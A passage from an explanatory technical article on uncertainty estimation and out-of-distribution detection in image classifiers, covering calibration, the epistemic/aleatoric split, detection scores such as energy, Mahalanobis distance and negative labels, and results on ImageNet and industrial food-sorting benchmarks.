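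*Evidential networks* output a distribution over possible predictions instead of a single prediction. For a classifier this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per class. The sum of the parameters represents the amount of evidence. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) spread belief evenly over every split from 0/100 to 100/0, while (100, 100) concentrate it near 50/50. The average prediction is 50/50 in both cases, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, but the epistemic part is 0.28 bits for (1, 1) and less than 0.01 bits for (100, 100).

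This also takes a single run, but ordinary training labels give the class of each image, not the right amount of evidence, so the scale of the evidence estimates depends heavily on how the designers set up the loss. The basic version tends to be overconfident on inputs very unlike the training data. One variant, the prior network, corrects this by training on examples of unfamiliar inputs, which helps only if those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs it later receives.

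### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort N predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin b, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions n_b in it:

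ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Suppose a network makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them right (80%), and makes 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The result depends somewhat on the choice of confidence bins.

A detector mostly needs a network's confidence to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, which is a different property from calibration. A network that gives every input a confidence of 80% and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold on its confidence can separate its errors from its correct answers. Confidence of 99% on every correct answer and 98% on every error would rank them perfectly, but the network would be badly calibrated if it made many errors. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) scores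 the two properties separately.

The standard fix for poor calibration is *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by a single number, the temperature. Engineers choose the temperature that works best on labelled data they kept out of training. With a temperature of 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 of the earlier aerial photograph become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The predicted class never changes. With only two classes, the ranking of inputs by confidence also stays the same, so temperature scaling only changes the threshold a detector needs.

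### Calibration under distribution shift

According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the image classifiers of the time were systematically overconfident, and later studies found that distribution shift made the problem worse. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues reported that newer designs were better calibrated, including under distribution shift.

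Hekler and colleagues compared three older classifiers with three newer ones on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On ordinary test photographs, the newer classifiers' confidence was lower than their accuracy. The newer ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.094, while the older ViT-B/16 was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. On a freshly collected set of photographs, the ECE of the older classifiers rose by between 0.016 and 0.051, and that of the newer ones fell by between 0.022 and 0.037.

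That fall in calibration error may reverse under a stronger shift. A shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so a network that starts out underconfident can become well calibrated and then overconfident as the shift grows. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, which would otherwise offset some of the shift's effect. On the most severely corrupted photographs, EVA, another of the newer networks, had an ECE 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. The advantage of newer designs probably also depends on their training data. After the researchers adapted several networks to photographs of skin lesions, calibration error rose along with classification error in all of them, including ConvNeXt.

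Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a different region. Ensembling and starting from a large pretrained model each improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images. For single networks, the most effective addition was to include irrelevant images (photographs of textures) in the data used for temperature scaling, about one for every ten relevant images. This made the scaled predictions less confident, which often worsened calibration on familiar images. For ensembles, including the irrelevant images often made calibration worse.

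Ensembles reduce miscalibration on corrupted images but don't eliminate it. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), Monte Carlo dropout had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.021 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.251 on severely corrupted versions. A deep ensemble had about the same accuracy on the corrupted images, 58%, and an ECE of 0.206, which means its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average.

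*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar pattern in models for satellite images. On images with added cloud, one model had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, because the temperature came from clear images. Ensembles helped somewhat. A Gaussian-process output layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, at similar accuracy. (Conformal prediction, which turns scores into sets of likely labels, also relies on new inputs resembling the held-out data.)

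### Whether the split is well defined

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unambiguous only within a chosen model of the situation. Its example is a coin toss, which is usually treated as aleatoric, although someone who measured the coin's initial motion precisely could predict the result better than chance. The split also depends on which sensors engineers choose. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so a second camera might resolve uncertainty from a blurred runway image that no amount of training data could remove.

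*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes keeping the terms but always stating which resource could reduce the uncertainty, such as more data, more features or a richer class of models. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the link between epistemic uncertainty and reducibility altogether, and cites earlier work that treats the source of uncertainty and its reducibility as separate questions. If the stated resource is more training examples of the same kind, from the same sensors, the coin toss is no longer a problem for the definition. However, a network could still be the wrong kind of model for the task, and extra data alone may not close that gap in its knowledge.

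### Whether the split can be measured

The entropy formula holds exactly for any set of predictions, but its two terms may not measure what their names suggest. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several requirements that mutual information fails, including that it be highest under complete ignorance. The earlier examples show this failure. The evidential network with parameters (1, 1) gives every split equal probability, which is about as ignorant as a two-class model can be, yet its epistemic uncertainty is 0.28 bits. The contradictory ensemble leaves only two possibilities, and its epistemic uncertainty is 0.92 bits.

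*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) also shows that when a small ensemble's average prediction is confident, only a small share of its total uncertainty can be epistemic. Suppose the average prediction of two members is 95/5. Their probabilities for the unlikely class must add up to 10%, so they disagree most when one gives it 0% and the other 10%. The total uncertainty is 0.29 bits, of which at most 0.05 (18%) can be epistemic, whatever the input. With ten members and the same average, nine could give the unlikely class 0% and one 50%, and the epistemic share could reach 65%.

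This matters because larger networks tend to be more confident. When Christensen and colleagues enlarged their networks from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share fell to about 20% in the largest, even though accuracy and OOD detection improved. They consider the arithmetic limit one cause among several. Another possible cause is that a large network already averages over many internal solutions, which would leave less disagreement between ensemble members.

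The two estimates also tend to rise and fall together. A 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between them and concluded that they capture much the same thing. *Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) reported a similar relationship in ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a mixture of familiar photographs and pictures of house numbers. The networks were only about 68% accurate on the photographs, far below the usual standard, so this experiment is weak evidence about more accurate networks.

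*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) offers the best defence of the split. It defines epistemic uncertainty as *regret*, the extra loss a network incurs compared with an ideal predictor that knows the true label probabilities. This gives the term a testable meaning. If the predictions come from the exact posterior and the loss is logarithmic, as is normal in training classifiers, the mutual information equals the expected regret.

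Measuring regret requires the true label probabilities, which Paplhám and colleagues approximated with a version of CIFAR-10 that has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 photographs. Measured this way, aleatoric uncertainty and regret had a correlation of 0.87. That could happen if networks err mostly on photographs that people also find ambiguous. A high correlation between estimates of the two may therefore reflect a real relationship, and does not by itself show that the split has failed.

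It doesn't show that the estimates are good, either. On two other datasets, where the total expected loss and the regret clearly differed, the best weighted sum of each method's two estimates came, in the median case, only 4% and 9% closer to an ideal selection of inputs than the better estimate alone. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) had more success with a design that takes the epistemic estimate from the variance of an ensemble and the aleatoric estimate from a separate component that learns ambiguity. The epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors, and the aleatoric one tracked ambiguous inputs. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore seems meaningful, but engineers who get both numbers from the same few softmax outputs should probably treat "epistemic uncertainty" as a name for disagreement between ensemble members.

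### Adding the probability of the input

Aldomà and colleagues' main objection is that the split leaves something out. Both of its terms describe uncertainty about the label, given that the input is a sensible one to ask about. They propose to model the input and the label together:

p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) × p(y | x, D)

Here p(y | x, D) is the usual predictive distribution, and p(x | D) is the probability of the input under the training distribution. They call uncertainty about the latter *domain uncertainty*. An ensemble that confidently classifies a house number would then still get a low joint score. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, likewise argue that uncertainty about the label is no substitute for asking where the input came from.

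Aldomà and colleagues showed the potential gain by removing the most suspicious images from their mixed test set and measuring accuracy on the rest. Choosing which images to remove by epistemic uncertainty gave lower accuracy than choosing by aleatoric uncertainty or the top softmax probability. Multiplying the top probability by the true p(x) worked much better, but no deployed system has access to it.

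Estimating it is very hard for images, and the paper acknowledges that generative models sometimes assign higher probability to unfamiliar data than to data like their training data. It also accepts that the standard split remains conceptually useful, because an engineer who saw only a low joint score would not know its cause, or whether to collect more training data, add a sensor or keep such inputs away from the network.

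## Scores for recognising unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can calculate how probable a photograph is under the training distribution, so detectors use scores they can compute from the network's output, its internal features or the raw input. Each score rests on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones, and each assumption fails for some inputs. In this section, as in most published tests, "unfamiliar" mostly describes inputs for which the classifier has no label.

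### Scores from the output

The top softmax probability works as a score if the network spreads its probability more evenly when an image belongs to none of its classes. Two alternatives use the logits directly. The *maximum logit* is simply the largest one. The *energy* combines them all:

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The logarithm is natural, and low energy suggests a familiar input. Many papers drop the minus sign and use the log-sum-exp, so that a high score suggests a familiar input.

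Suppose one image has the logits (5, 0, 0) and another has (15, 10, 10). The gaps between logits are the same, so both images get a top softmax probability of 0.987. The log-sum-exp is 5.01 for the first and 15.01 for the second. A detector that uses softmax probability gives both images the same score, while one that uses energy rates the first as much more suspicious. The maximum logits, 5 and 15, would separate the images almost as well. In general, the log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum logit by at most log n, where n is the number of classes, so the two scores often rank images similarly.

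*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which proposed the score, compares a familiar image with a picture of a house number. Their top softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, but their log-sum-exps were 11.19 and 7.11. The logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp. Both terms tend to be larger for familiar images, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

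Familiar images tend to have larger logits because, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), ordinary classifier training pushes down the energy of the training data. But the training loss depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to every logit of an image would leave the loss unchanged. The tendency is therefore a by-product of training, and there is no guarantee that it extends to a particular new image.

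Li and colleagues gave pictures of striped textures to networks trained on ImageNet. Top softmax probability, maximum logit, energy and entropy all separated these pictures from familiar photographs only about as well as chance. Energy also doesn't prevent the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues proved. If the top logit grows as an input moves away from the training data, the energy score makes the input look increasingly familiar.

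Other output scores process the same numbers further. ODIN (2017) divides the logits by a temperature and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) fitted an isolation forest to all the softmax probabilities instead of using only the largest. An isolation forest splits the data at random values and flags points that take few splits to separate from the rest.

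### Scores from the features

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. If h is the list of features, μ_c the average for class c and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together within a class, the squared distance is

M²(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

For example, a network might have two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 3 and 1 within each class. Runway images centre on (0, 0) and road images on (12, 6). Two new images, A and B, have features (6, 0) and (0, 4). B is closer to the runway centre in ordinary distance, 4 against 6, but it is four standard deviations away, while A is only two. A's squared Mahalanobis distance from the runway centre is therefore 6²/3² = 4, and B's is 4²/1² = 16. Both are further from the road centre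 (40 and 20), so their scores are 4 and 16, and B is the more suspicious image.

The method assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution, and that new classes fall outside these distributions. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network classified its own three classes with 95% accuracy, but that task did not require features that separate dogs from cats, and the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. The AUROC for detecting the dogs was 0.537, barely better than chance.

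Even when the useful features exist, the distance also includes many that don't help. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated the familiar images from one unfamiliar set, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. A deployed detector cannot do this, because it would need the unfamiliar images in advance. The best 32 directions for one unfamiliar set also made detection worse on others. *Relative Mahalanobis distance* partly corrects for the unhelpful features by subtracting the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training images. It helps a lot with some networks and hardly at all with others.

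*Nearest-neighbour* scores avoid the assumption about clouds, so the familiar region can have any shape. They measure the distance from the new image's features to those of the k-th closest training image. Dogs whose features overlap with those of cats still go undetected. The detector also has to store the training features and search them for every input. For 1.2 million ImageNet photographs with 2,048 features each, storage takes about 10 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. *OpenOOD v1.5* found that some detectors, including nearest neighbours, can take orders of magnitude longer to run than the simplest scores. It also warns that stored features may expose private training data.

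*Activation clipping* changes the features before the network computes its logits. ReAct, the best-known version, replaces each feature hᵢ with min(hᵢ, c) and then calculates the energy as usual. It is based on the assumption that unfamiliar images often produce a few abnormally large features, which inflate the logits. Suppose a logit is the sum of three features, and the features are (1, 1, 1) for a familiar image and (0, 0, 9) for an unfamiliar one. The logits are 3 and 9, so the unfamiliar image appears more familiar. With c = 2, the logits become 3 and 2, so the familiar image correctly has the larger one.

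Whether this helps depends on the network. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, ReAct raised the energy score's AUROC on far-OOD images from 0.89 to 0.94 for ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, but slightly lowered it on CIFAR-10. ReAct and ASH, which prunes and rescales features, both did much worse with transformer networks than with ResNet-50.

In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) build on clipping. They argue that ResNet-50 loses information when it averages each small grid of activations to produce its last features. They compute the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each grid, cap these values, add them up, and multiply the usual score by the total. On four unfamiliar image sets, ResNet-50 with the energy score accepted 57% of the images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. ReAct reduced this to 31%, and combining ReAct with the new multiplier reduced it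 to 17%. The gain over an earlier rescaling method was marginal when the task was to tell CIFAR-10 from the similar CIFAR-100.

A *box monitor* is simpler. It records the smallest and largest value of each feature over the training images of each class, and flags an input if any feature falls outside the range for the predicted class. It stores only two numbers per feature and class, and an engineer can see which feature caused the flag. But a box can include large regions with no training data. For example, if a class's training features all lie close to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (10, 10), the box covers the whole square and accepts (0, 10), which is far from all of them. Using several smaller boxes per class would leave less empty space.

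Boxes can also raise many false alarms. If the ranges come from 1,999 images, a new image from the same source has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling outside the range for any given feature. With 512 independent features, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵¹², or 40%. Real features are correlated, so the true rate would be lower, but engineers would probably still need to widen the ranges.

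The Gram method applies a similar idea to products of activations, taken from several layers, which gives it some information about unusual combinations.

### Scores from the input itself

The brightness, saturation and edge checks that Dario and colleagues used don't need a neural network. They rely on unfamiliar images having unusual overall statistics. This is a reasonable assumption for a covered lens, but an unfamiliar object, such as a dog on a sunny road, can be as bright as a familiar one, such as a car.

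Such checks may still catch inputs that more elaborate scores miss. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) collected 3.1 million images of small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine, and tested 22 detectors on classifiers of nuts, grains and other foods. They also made images with 25 kinds of simulated fault, such as camera failures and transmission errors. With thresholds set to accept 95% of the familiar food images, the top softmax probability accepted 62% of the faulty images and the Gram method accepted 0.4%.

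*Reconstruction error* measures how poorly a second network, trained to compress and restore the training images, restores an input image x. If R(x) is the restored image, the score is ‖x − R(x)‖², the sum of the squared differences between pixels. Lu and colleagues describe variants that hide parts of the image and fill them in, or add noise and remove it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. All these methods rely on the second network restoring familiar images better than unfamiliar ones. But Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet often restored noisy pictures of textures accurately, although it had not been trained on such pictures. The model had presumably learned something general about cleaning up images.

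*Generative likelihood* is a more direct estimate of the input's probability. Engineers fit a model p(x) to the training images and flag inputs with a low log p(x).

Such models sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones, partly because p(x) is a density, and the point of highest density need not resemble any sample. For example, an image could consist of 3,072 independent values, as many as in a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest where every value is zero, which is a uniform grey image. But a sample's squared values average about 1, so almost every sample lies about √3072 ≈ 55 units from the grey image. The log-density at the grey image is about 3072/2 = 1,536 higher than at a typical sample. A perfect model of this distribution would therefore give the grey image the highest likelihood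 but almost never generate it.

Under the model, plainer images with the same average but a variance of 0.25 have an expected log-density 1,152 higher than that of the training images. A whole set of unfamiliar images can therefore look more "probable" than the data the model learned from. Real generative models have a further problem. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that *normalizing flows*, models that calculate an exact density, tend to learn correlations between nearby pixels rather than what the image shows.

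*Typicality* is the usual alternative to density. A typicality test checks whether an input lies in the region where samples normally fall. A test based on distance from grey would flag the grey image, because its distance is 0 and a typical sample's is 55. A test based on average pixel value would treat the same image as typical, because its average is exactly 0 and samples have averages close to 0. Li and colleagues conclude that somebody has to choose which quantity to test, and that the right choice depends on what counts as unfamiliar.

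The same is true of how much detail the model captures. In another of their examples, a training set contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the breed frequencies then makes every dog look 100 times more suspicious than a cat, which doesn't help if the goal is to detect photographs of cars.

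Even the true density p(x) can be the wrong score, because the best way to rank inputs is by the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), which also depends on the unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar values from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The true density gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is 0.86. Flagging larger values gives 0.92. A model centred far below 0 would produce the same ranking as flagging larger values, despite fitting the familiar data very badly. The researchers found a similar effect with real features, where detection of one unfamiliar set steadily improved as they made a Gaussian model fit the familiar features less well.

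### Training with unfamiliar examples

All the scores so far can be added to an existing classifier. *Outlier exposure* instead retrains the classifier on a collection of unrelated images, for which it should give every class the same probability. The training loss is

L = (average loss on familiar images) + α × (average of −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ on unrelated images)

where α sets the importance of the second term. With three classes, that term is smallest, at 1.10, when each probability is one third. For a confident prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 it is 3.08, so training discourages confidence on unrelated images. At runtime the detector can use the top softmax probability as before.

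The method depends on the training outliers resembling the unfamiliar images that arrive later. Diers and Pigorsch wrote in 2022 that networks usually generalise to outliers they were not trained on. The results in *OpenOOD v1.5* are mixed. For a classifier of CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88, but one of the two near-OOD test sets closely resembled the training outliers. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, it raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85 and lowered the far-OOD AUROC from 0.90 to 0.89.

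Outlier exposure also lowers accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 tests of *OpenOOD v1.5*, accuracy on ordinary test images fell by less than half a percentage point, but the drop is much larger under covariate shift. Li and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one normally and one with outlier exposure, and tested them on images of the same classes from other collections and on images with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10%, which they attribute to training the network to be uncertain over a large range of inputs. Outlier exposure could therefore be a poor choice for the runway network, which would recognise more strange images but find fewer runways in fog.

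An alternative is to add a class for "none of these", so that a classifier of cats and dogs has three outputs. This gives the network a correct output to choose for a frog. But the training examples for the new class have to represent everything else in the world. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

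Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, generate the examples during training instead. Their extra class starts with only random noise. After each round of training, a second network produces images intended to fit each of the classifier's classes, and those that leave the classifier unusually uncertain are added to the extra class for the next round. The method accepted almost no unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. However, the familiar images were small grey pictures of handwritten digits or clothing, which are much easier than photographs. The result is therefore little evidence of how the method would perform with a camera on an aircraft.

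### Detectors that compare images with words

Vision-language models let developers describe unfamiliar things in words instead of collecting pictures of them. Most detectors built on these models use CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images. CLIP turns each image or text into a list of numbers, and its training raised the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction) of matching pairs. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the most similar. MCM, an early detector, applies a softmax to these similarities and uses the largest result as its score.

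NegLabel adds thousands of *negative labels*, words far in meaning from the known classes. If h is the image, eᵢ a known class name, eⱼ⁻ a negative label and τ a temperature, the score is

S(x) = Σᵢ exp(cos(h, eᵢ)/τ) / [ Σᵢ exp(cos(h, eᵢ)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(cos(h, eⱼ⁻)/τ) ]

A low score indicates an unfamiliar input. Suppose the known classes are "cat" and "dog", and a photograph of a frog has a similarity of 0.22 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog". With τ = 0.01, a softmax over the two classes assigns 88% to "cat". Adding the negative label "frog", which has a similarity of 0.28, lowers S to 0.003.

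This assumes that a negative label fits the unfamiliar image better than any class name does, and that no negative label fits a familiar one. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a familiar image of a triceratops that the detector rejected because "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, scored higher than "triceratops". Many weak matches can also add up to outweigh the correct class. NegLabel picks words that are far from the class names, but a word can be far from a class name and still close to that class's images. Xu and colleagues therefore compare candidate words with the average training image of each class, and keep a word only if, for every class, it is further from the average image than the class name is. They also add negative labels at runtime, derived from images that the detector has rejected with high confidence.

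*Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a multi-round conversation with a multimodal language model. It reports consistent improvements over EOE, an earlier method in which a language model suggests names for possible unfamiliar classes.

### Results on near and far novelty

*OpenOOD v1.5* supplies the standard near and far sets for ImageNet. For CIFAR, it separates them mostly by content, counting other objects as near and digits and textures as far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too diverse for that, so *OpenOOD v1.5* classes a set as near if existing detectors did badly on it, which means that the near label on ImageNet partly reflects difficulty.

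In *ICONIC-444*, near inputs are other foods and far inputs are things like glass and stones. The table gives the AUROC on both benchmarks. The first two columns are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and the last two are averages over two smaller networks and four food-sorting tasks.

| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | ICONIC-444, near | ICONIC-444, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
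| Maximum logit | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| ReAct (clipping) | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gram | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The Gram method is the best of these on images from the sorting machine but one of the worst on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that objects photographed alone against a constant blue background produce tidy clusters of features, which favours feature scores. ImageNet photographs vary much more, and researchers developed many of the clipping methods on ImageNet. An engineer choosing a detector should probably test it on images from the camera it will be used with and give little weight to published rankings.

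The energy score's advantage over softmax also disappears on the near sets. Images that look obviously different to a person can be harder for a detector than subtly different ones. When Krumpl and colleagues gave the food classifiers photographs of landscapes, animals and other unrelated scenes, the energy score's AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.78 for other foods.

Even the best of the 22 detectors, the Gram method, would accept many unfamiliar inputs. Krumpl and colleagues consider discarding 5% of good food unacceptable, so they also report results at a threshold that accepts 99% of it. At that threshold, the Gram method accepted 55% of the near images and 37% of the far ones. In the almond-sorting task, it accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts even at a threshold that accepts only 95% of good food.

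*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares several vision-language detectors on the ImageNet sets of *OpenOOD v1.5*. One of them is its own method, CoEvo, which updates its image and text references at runtime. The last column below shows accuracy on the familiar classes.

| Detector | Based on | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
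| SCALE | classifier | 0.81 | 0.97 | 76% |
| ASH with AugMix training | classifier | 0.82 | 0.96 | 78% |
| MCM | vision-language model | 0.60 | 0.85 | 66% |
| NegLabel | vision-language model | 0.75 | 0.95 | 67% |
| AdaNeg | vision-language model | 0.77 | 0.96 | 67% |
| CoEvo with NegLabel | vision-language model | 0.75 | 0.97 | 67% |
| LAPT | vision-language model | 0.83 | 0.94 | 68% |

Negative labels clearly improve on MCM, especially for far images. But conventional classifiers do about as well on the far sets, and better than most of the vision-language detectors on the near ones. The best near result in *OpenOOD v1.5* was already 0.822, from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains a classifier on randomly altered images and was not designed for detection. The best near result in this 2026 table is 0.826. Xu and colleagues report a near-OOD gain of 5.5 percentage points over existing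 methods, so there is still some progress. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, CoEvo with NegLabel accepts 15% of far images and 65% of near ones.

An average over far sets can also hide large differences between them. In *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026), a larger CLIP model accepted 1% of unfamiliar plants at that threshold but 38% of textures. On the industrial images of *ICONIC-444*, CLIP had no clear advantage over smaller networks.

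Large pretrained models also make it less clear which inputs count as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that networks detected one ImageNet test set much better when their pretraining data had included its classes. A good score on such a set may therefore mean that the network saw the classes in training, even though they were not on its label list.

*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured which concepts vision-language models can match to pictures. The researchers collected images for 560 phrases, including recent, fictional and culturally specific things, and removed images close to common categories. A model "recognised" a concept if the similarity between the image and the phrase exceeded a threshold, set so that about 95% of ordinary background images stayed below it for every phrase. Recognition rates across the 37 models ranged from 1% to 80%, and from 0.5%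 to 60% on a harder subset. On that subset, models released in 2025 averaged 52%, compared with 51% for those from 2024. If a model cannot match a new object to its own name, a negative label with that name is unlikely to help.

All these results count only new classes as unfamiliar, and most of the tests don't include familiar classes in unusual conditions. *OpenOOD v1.5* also ran a version of its test in which corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known ImageNet classes counted as familiar. The AUROC of the top softmax probability fell from 0.76 to 0.61 on the near-OOD sets and from 0.85 to 0.72 on the far-OOD sets, and most other detectors lost more than 0.10 on the near-OOD sets. The detectors tended to flag a blurred photo of a dog as a new class, even when the classifier could still label it correctly.

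## Whether an uncertain prediction means an unfamiliar input

A detector that flags a blurred photograph of a dog as a new class is responding to something real, because blur does make a classifier less certain. But the dog is still a dog. Li and colleagues argue that designers cannot remove errors of this kind by improving the score, because an ordinary classifier never learns the information that the score would need. Their argument has five steps:

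1. An OOD detector should establish whether an input came from some distribution other than the training distribution.
2. An ordinary classifier trains only on familiar examples, and this training rewards only features that help to tell the known classes apart.
3. A score computed from its output therefore measures how uncertain it is about which known class to choose, and a score computed from its features measures how unusual those features are.
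4. Either score can be low for an unfamiliar input and high for a familiar one.
5. Some detection errors will therefore remain, whichever of these scores the designers use.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is clearly true of some inputs, so the disagreement is mostly about how many inputs it is true of and whether larger models or better uncertainty estimates would help.

### How often the scores fail

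The clearest failures come from networks with very few classes. For the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis distance detected unseen dogs with an AUROC of just 0.537. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to tell cars from trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate them.

A network that has to distinguish 1,000 classes needs more varied features. To test whether these features are varied enough to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle* on the features of each of four ImageNet classifiers. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both kinds, which no deployed detector has. When tested on images it had not seen, even the oracle could not fully separate familiar images from those in the harder unfamiliar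 sets. The researchers call the shortfall (one minus the oracle's AUROC) an irreducible error for any score that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might do better.

Larger models reduce this error slowly. The largest model in the comparison was a version of DINOv2, an image model pretrained on internet-scale data. The hardest unfamiliar set, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky introduced in *ImageNet-OOD*, has classes that do not overlap in meaning with ImageNet's. Even the largest model's error on this set was more than 5 percentage points, so the oracle's AUROC was a little under 0.95. That is still fairly good. The bigger problem for large models was that the best of six existing scores fell well short of the oracle. Much of that gap closed when the researchers kept only the most useful features, but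 a deployed detector cannot identify which features those are.

A separate problem with output scores is that familiar images can be ambiguous. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although many show several things, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the images with more than one valid label. These images come from the training distribution, but the classifiers were much less certain about them than about other familiar images. Output scores separated them from the ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The researchers chose this subset because they expected it to be difficult, so the figure does not describe average performance.

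On average across 14 networks and three unfamiliar image sets, the top softmax probability accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. The maximum logit, energy and entropy all accepted more than 60%. The rates varied widely between networks. Using the maximum logit, a ResNet-50 accepted 80% of the ImageNet-OOD images and the largest DINOv2 model accepted 45%.

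The problem also affects text. Li and colleagues tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, with 96% accuracy on familiar sentence pairs. When the pairs came from image captions instead, detectors based on the model's output scores accepted at least 95% of them as familiar at the usual threshold, which is no better than random scores would do.

Adding the softmax score to the Mahalanobis distance improved the detection of textures for some networks, but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets. The network computes the logits from the features, so if an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one, it also has the same logits, and combining the scores cannot separate the two.

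### The argument from unlimited data

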